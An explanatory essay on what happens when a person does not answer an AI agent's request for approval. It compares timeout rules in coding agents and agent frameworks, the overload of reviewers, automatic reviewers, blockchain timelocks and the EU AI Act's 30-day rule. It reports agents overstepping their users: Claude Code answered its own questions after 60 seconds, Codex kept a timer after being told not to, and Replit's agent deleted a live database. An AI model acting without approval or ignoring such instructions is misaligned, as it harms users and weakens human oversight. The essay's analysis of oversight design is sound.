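An agent that maintains an online shop might propose deleting a batch of old orders. A program outside the model intercepts the command before it reaches the database, stores it, notifies a person and, in many designs, starts a timer. The person can approve, refuse or change the command. If the time runs out first, a timeout rule determines what happens to it. In a time-boxed hold, which corresponds to level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, the command runs.

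*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an experimental system that checks and records what agents do. If an action matches a rule that requires approval, PunkGo calculates the computing resources the action will use and reserves that amount from the agent's budget. It then writes the request into a permanent log and tells the agent that the action is on hold. The agent can do other work while it waits. If a person approves the action, PunkGo runs its checks again before recording it, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime.

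The second check matters more the longer the hold lasts. A command to delete all but the newest backup might be harmless on Friday. But if the newest backup turns out to be corrupt on Monday, a timer that runs the command then without a second check would destroy the only good copies.

Software can hold an agent's action for a very long time while it waits for a reviewer. Anthropic's guide for developers building agents on its Claude models describes how a program can save the session, shut down and resume when somebody answers. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes holds that last for months or years without keeping the agent running. A designer who counts silence as approval is therefore doing so for speed, since the technology rarely requires it.

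### What products do when nobody answers

Current products and designs use four kinds of timeout rule:

- Refusal. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, treats a command as denied if no decision arrives in time, according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* also block a command when nobody can be reached. PunkGo likewise treats a timeout as a refusal.
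- An error. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that its toolkit returns an error if an action needs permission and the developer has not connected anything that could grant it. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. Its example of a timeout stops the claim with an error after seven days.
- More waiting. Anthropic's guide lets a request for permission stay open indefinitely. An older version, which survives on the site jaan-to, gave people 60 seconds and then assumed a refusal. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes a similar pause in Codex, the company's coding agent, which lasts until the user's program responds.
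- Execution. Devin, a coding agent, waits 30 seconds for comments on its plan and then goes ahead, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. Google's coding agent Jules approves its own plan after a time if the user navigates away. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience, "so there is no need to babysit".

At least two well-known products treat silence as approval by default, but for a plan rather than for a particular risky command. Devin may not apply its 30-second rule to every plan. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* describes a version that waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeds.

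A bad plan usually does less harm than a bad command. Google's Jules works in a virtual machine on a copy of the user's code, so a misguided plan mostly wastes time, provided somebody reads the result before using it. Google has also added a second agent that criticises plans no person will review. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reports that this agent reduced task failures by 9.5 per cent. The figure does not measure how many plans the user would have rejected.

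Owners can also let individual commands run when nobody is reachable to approve them. *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, an unofficial guide from OpenClaw Playbook, lists a setting called "full" that runs everything in that case, and urges extreme caution with it.

A developer could even choose deemed approval by accident. Cloudflare's simplest example waits seven days for approval of an expense and then processes it without checking whether anybody approved. A later example on the same page does check, and treats an empty answer as a timeout. If a timeout produces an empty answer in both examples, code copied from the first would process the expense even though nobody had approved it.

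### Questions that answered themselves

Coding agents also ask questions, such as which of two approaches the user prefers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began to answer its own questions if the user did not reply within 60 seconds. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer reports that three times in one day, he was still thinking about a question when he noticed that the agent had picked an answer and started work.

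A complaint on GitHub, a code-sharing site, received 384 thumbs-ups and 143 comments, according to nocode.tech. Anthropic then made waiting the default again. Users can now choose to turn on a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

Thariq, the engineer responsible, apologised on the forum Hacker News. He said that questions had been holding up long jobs, and that the change should have been optional and announced. He had not designed the questions as a safety check, but realised that some users had come to treat them as one. Users there disagreed about the feature. One had left the agent on what he hoped would be hours of work, and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask him something. Another was still reading the agent's answer, and had not reached the question, when the agent accepted a reply.

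OpenAI's Codex has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, reports that some Codex questions resolve automatically after 60 seconds, and that users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to prevent this at the end of July. Mercer says that requests to run a command follow different rules.

Separating questions from requests for permission is harder than it seems. For example, answering "Which of these two databases should I clear?" authorises a deletion. A designer who lets questions time out has to make sure that none of them also serves as a request for permission.

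Cursor, another coding tool, also lets its questions expire. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a thread on the company's forum, a user asked for more time and for a more accurate message to the model. The reply acknowledged that nobody could change the timeout and that the model receives the same message whether the user skipped the question or ran out of time. The message therefore doesn't distinguish a user who is still thinking about the answer from one who doesn't care.

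The September version of Codex handles slow readers better. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a countdown on new questions that disappears as soon as the user opens the answer box or starts typing. This resembles the tolling of a permit clock. It protects anyone who has begun to answer, but not a user who is away or has not finished reading the question.

### Forty holds an hour

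Any such timer works only if someone has time to review each hold. Suppose one reviewer oversees several agents that together produce 40 holds an hour, and needs five minutes to read each one properly. She can read only 12 an hour, so the other 28 (70 per cent) expire unread.

A longer window does not change this. If each hold lasts a day instead of ten minutes, the first holds take longer to expire, but the backlog still grows by 28 requests an hour and the same share eventually goes unread. Over an eight-hour day, 320 requests arrive and she reads 96. A longer window helps only if the rush is temporary. If 40 requests arrive at nine in the morning and no more follow, she finishes them at 12.20, so a four-hour window is long enough but a one-hour window is not.

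Now suppose that 5 per cent of the proposed actions are harmful, she reads requests in no particular order, and she never makes a mistake about the ones she reads. The default decides what happens to the rest:

| Each hour, among the 28 unread holds | Silence means execution | Silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1.4 | 0 |
| Sound actions that do not go ahead | 0 | 26.6 |

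Execution is the less damaging default only if a harmful action does less than 19 times as much damage as blocking a sound one. That is plausible for renaming files but not for deleting customers' orders. If actions keep waiting after the deadline instead of being refused, the 26.6 sound actions are only delayed, provided the reviewer eventually catches up.

If the reviewer misses 40 per cent of the harmful actions she reads, roughly the rate at which people in Yan's experiment let through unrequested actions, another 0.24 harmful actions go ahead each hour under either default. She could clear the queue by spending 90 seconds on each request instead of five minutes. No hold would then expire, and every action would be logged as approved by a person, but she would probably miss more of the harmful ones.

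Wang and colleagues also warn that users can get into the habit of approving prompts without reading them. A single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of prompts, which the researchers compare to browser security warnings. Users clicked through those warnings without reading them more than 90 per cent of the time.

Sorting the requests helps more than lengthening the window. If an automatic check can place nine in ten of the harmful actions among the 12 that the reviewer reads, only 0.2 harmful actions an hour remain unread, along with 27.8 sound ones. Execution is then the better default as long as a harmful action does less than 139 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind. Rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, based on how much damage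 each could do and whether anyone could undo it, and a person reviews only the rest.

Automatic review can shrink the queue much further. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but an automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer who reads 12 requests an hour would need 60 hours for 720 requests but only 15 minutes for three. The illustration does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If 1% were, about seven bad actions went ahead without human review.

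Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code in early August 2026, according to its *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that automatic review led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. Its researchers had a model grade the harmfulness of sessions that a safety system had flagged. This is the company's own evidence, and people who chose automatic review may have given the agent different work from those who approved each step. Wang and colleagues also object that text that misleads an agent may also mislead a second model that checks it. Still, automatic review should be compared with a tired person clicking "approve".

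### A two-day delay on a blockchain

For years, some financial services on blockchains have made approved changes wait before taking effect. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs on it can hold and lend money, and people who own a service's tokens can vote to change its program. A timelock stores an approved change and prevents anyone from running it for a fixed period, during which everybody can read it. On Compound, a lending service, the delay has been two days, after which anyone can run the change.

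In July 2024, Compound's token holders narrowly approved a proposal to move 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product run by a group around a large holder known as Humpy. Critics called the proposal an attack on the treasury, which Humpy's side denied. Within days, before the tokens had moved, Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

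In September 2021, nobody caught a programming error in a change to how Compound distributed its tokens, either during the vote or during the delay that followed. Once the change took effect, the program began to overpay some users. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, estimated that up to 280,000 tokens were at risk, worth more than 80 million dollars at the time. Nobody could stop the payments immediately, because any change to the program, including the repair, had to go through a process of about seven days.

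The harm in 2024 was easy to see because anyone could understand a transfer of 499,000 tokens, and people who stood to lose money had a reason to look. The 2021 error was in the program's logic, and two more days of the same kind of reading would probably not have revealed it. A delay also helps only if someone can use it to stop the action. Compound's critics had to bargain with the proposer, who might have refused.

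A delay before execution is likely to be a weaker safeguard for AI agents' actions than for changes to Compound. Members of a blockchain service like Compound may vote on a few changes a month, and thousands of people are free to examine each one. An agent may send dozens of requests in an afternoon to one person who has other work to do, and nobody else will see them.

### Thirty days of silence under the EU AI Act

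The European Union's AI Act uses deemed approval for some tests of AI systems. Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit, before they go on the market. The company must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, both the test and the plan count as approved.

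If a country's law does not provide for tacit approval, the test still needs an authorisation, so the same plan could go ahead after a month of silence in one member state but have to wait in another. Approval under Article 60 also does not replace any ethical review that other laws require.

The act also limits the harm a test can do if nobody read its plan. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time. The company must be able to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. The authority can inspect the test without notice, and can still suspend or end it after the 30 days.

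Article 60 resembles the 30-day rule for American clinical trials in these respects, and the same argument about limited harm supports it. That argument is weaker where reversing a decision would not undo its effects. An employer can disregard a faulty ranking, but someone else may already have the job that the last-ranked applicant wanted.

The act's general start date was 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 60 is in a separate chapter on innovation, so the 30-day rule appears to apply already.

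Article 60 does not require a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether any 2026 scheme for reviewing such models lets a release proceed because a set period has ended. A scheme with a fixed testing period is comparable to deemed approval only if the reviewer can block the release during that period and loses that power when it ends. If a developer gives a government 30 days to test a model but may release it whatever the testers find, the government's silence does not amount to approval.

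### When execution after silence is defensible

One argument for letting a hold end in execution is that some actions are urgent. Suppose an agent detects at 3 a.m. that somebody is using a stolen password, and proposes to lock the account. If it waits until 9 a.m. for the owner to respond, the thief may have already emptied the account. Locking it is the better default as long as a mistaken lock does little harm and the owner can undo it.

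But the owner could have authorised this lock in advance, and then the agent would not need a hold. A timer helps only if someone who happens to be awake could improve the decision within a minute or two and the danger can wait that long. The agent may also be wrong about the emergency, as the Patriot system was when it mistook aircraft for missiles. Compound's experience suggests speeding up only actions that stop something. A standing power to pause payments would have limited the losses in 2021 without shortening the delay for other changes.

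The argument for letting reversible actions proceed is stronger, provided that somebody will notice a mistake and has the means to correct it. Anthropic's harm scale gives 0 to overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine, 7 to deleting rows from a database that a business relies on, and 10 to irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. An agent can safely proceed with actions at the bottom of this scale, but it may not know where a given action falls. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during what was supposed to be development work, because its permissions were too broad. Someone who had agreed to let reversible actions proceed might well have thought that development work qualified.

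Product designers most often cite absent reviewers as the reason for letting a held action execute. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, points out that if the user steps away from a question, the agent's work stops until she returns. This delay matters less when the agent has other work it can do. PunkGo's agents can continue with other work while one action is on hold, so an unanswered request about deleting orders need not stop an agent from updating the shop's prices.

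The user can also decide before leaving what an agent should do if she doesn't reply. Mercer suggests telling it to choose the narrowest option for read-only research, and to stop and wait before deleting anything, spending money or contacting anybody. The agent then acts without a reply because the user has agreed to this for a known kind of decision, which she had not done when Claude Code began to answer for her. An agent may not follow such an instruction, though. Mercer notes that some users found Codex still set a timer after they had told it not to.

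The main argument against executing an action when the reviewer misses the deadline is that some actions, such as emailing 10,000 customers, cannot be undone. This argument is usually decisive when refusal only causes a delay, but refusal can be irreversible too. If an agent asks to renew a shop's web address on the last possible day and nobody answers, refusing by default may mean the shop loses the address for good. So the designer cannot assume that refusal is safe, and has to compare the harm of wrongly executing an action with the harm of wrongly refusing it.

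Another objection is that reviewers can be overloaded, whether or not anybody intends it. If silence means execution and requests arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, every additional request increases the share that goes ahead unread, so a busy agent gets less supervision than a quiet one. Extra reviewers would help, as extra staff did at the FDA, but the number of agents can grow faster than an office can hire people to review them.

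PunkGo tries to discourage needless requests by charging the agent a fifth of an action's cost whenever a person refuses it or the time runs out. This deterrent is limited. With a budget of 1,000 units and actions that cost 15 each, as in one of Zhang's tests, an agent could have 66 requests waiting at once, enough to keep the reviewer busy for five and a half hours. This is a minor concern for a user who gets three requests a day, as long as she is there to see them.

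That condition is the hardest to satisfy, because a timer runs out in the same way whether the reviewer has read the request and is content or is asleep. A designer could start the countdown only when the reviewer opens the request, so that silence at least comes from someone who has had the chance to object. But then the request stalls while she is away, which is the problem the timer was meant to solve. Jules does the opposite and approves its plan because the user has left. This is a reasonable way to save time on a draft in a copy of the code, but with a command that deletes orders, it would give the agent the most freedom when nobody is there to stop it.
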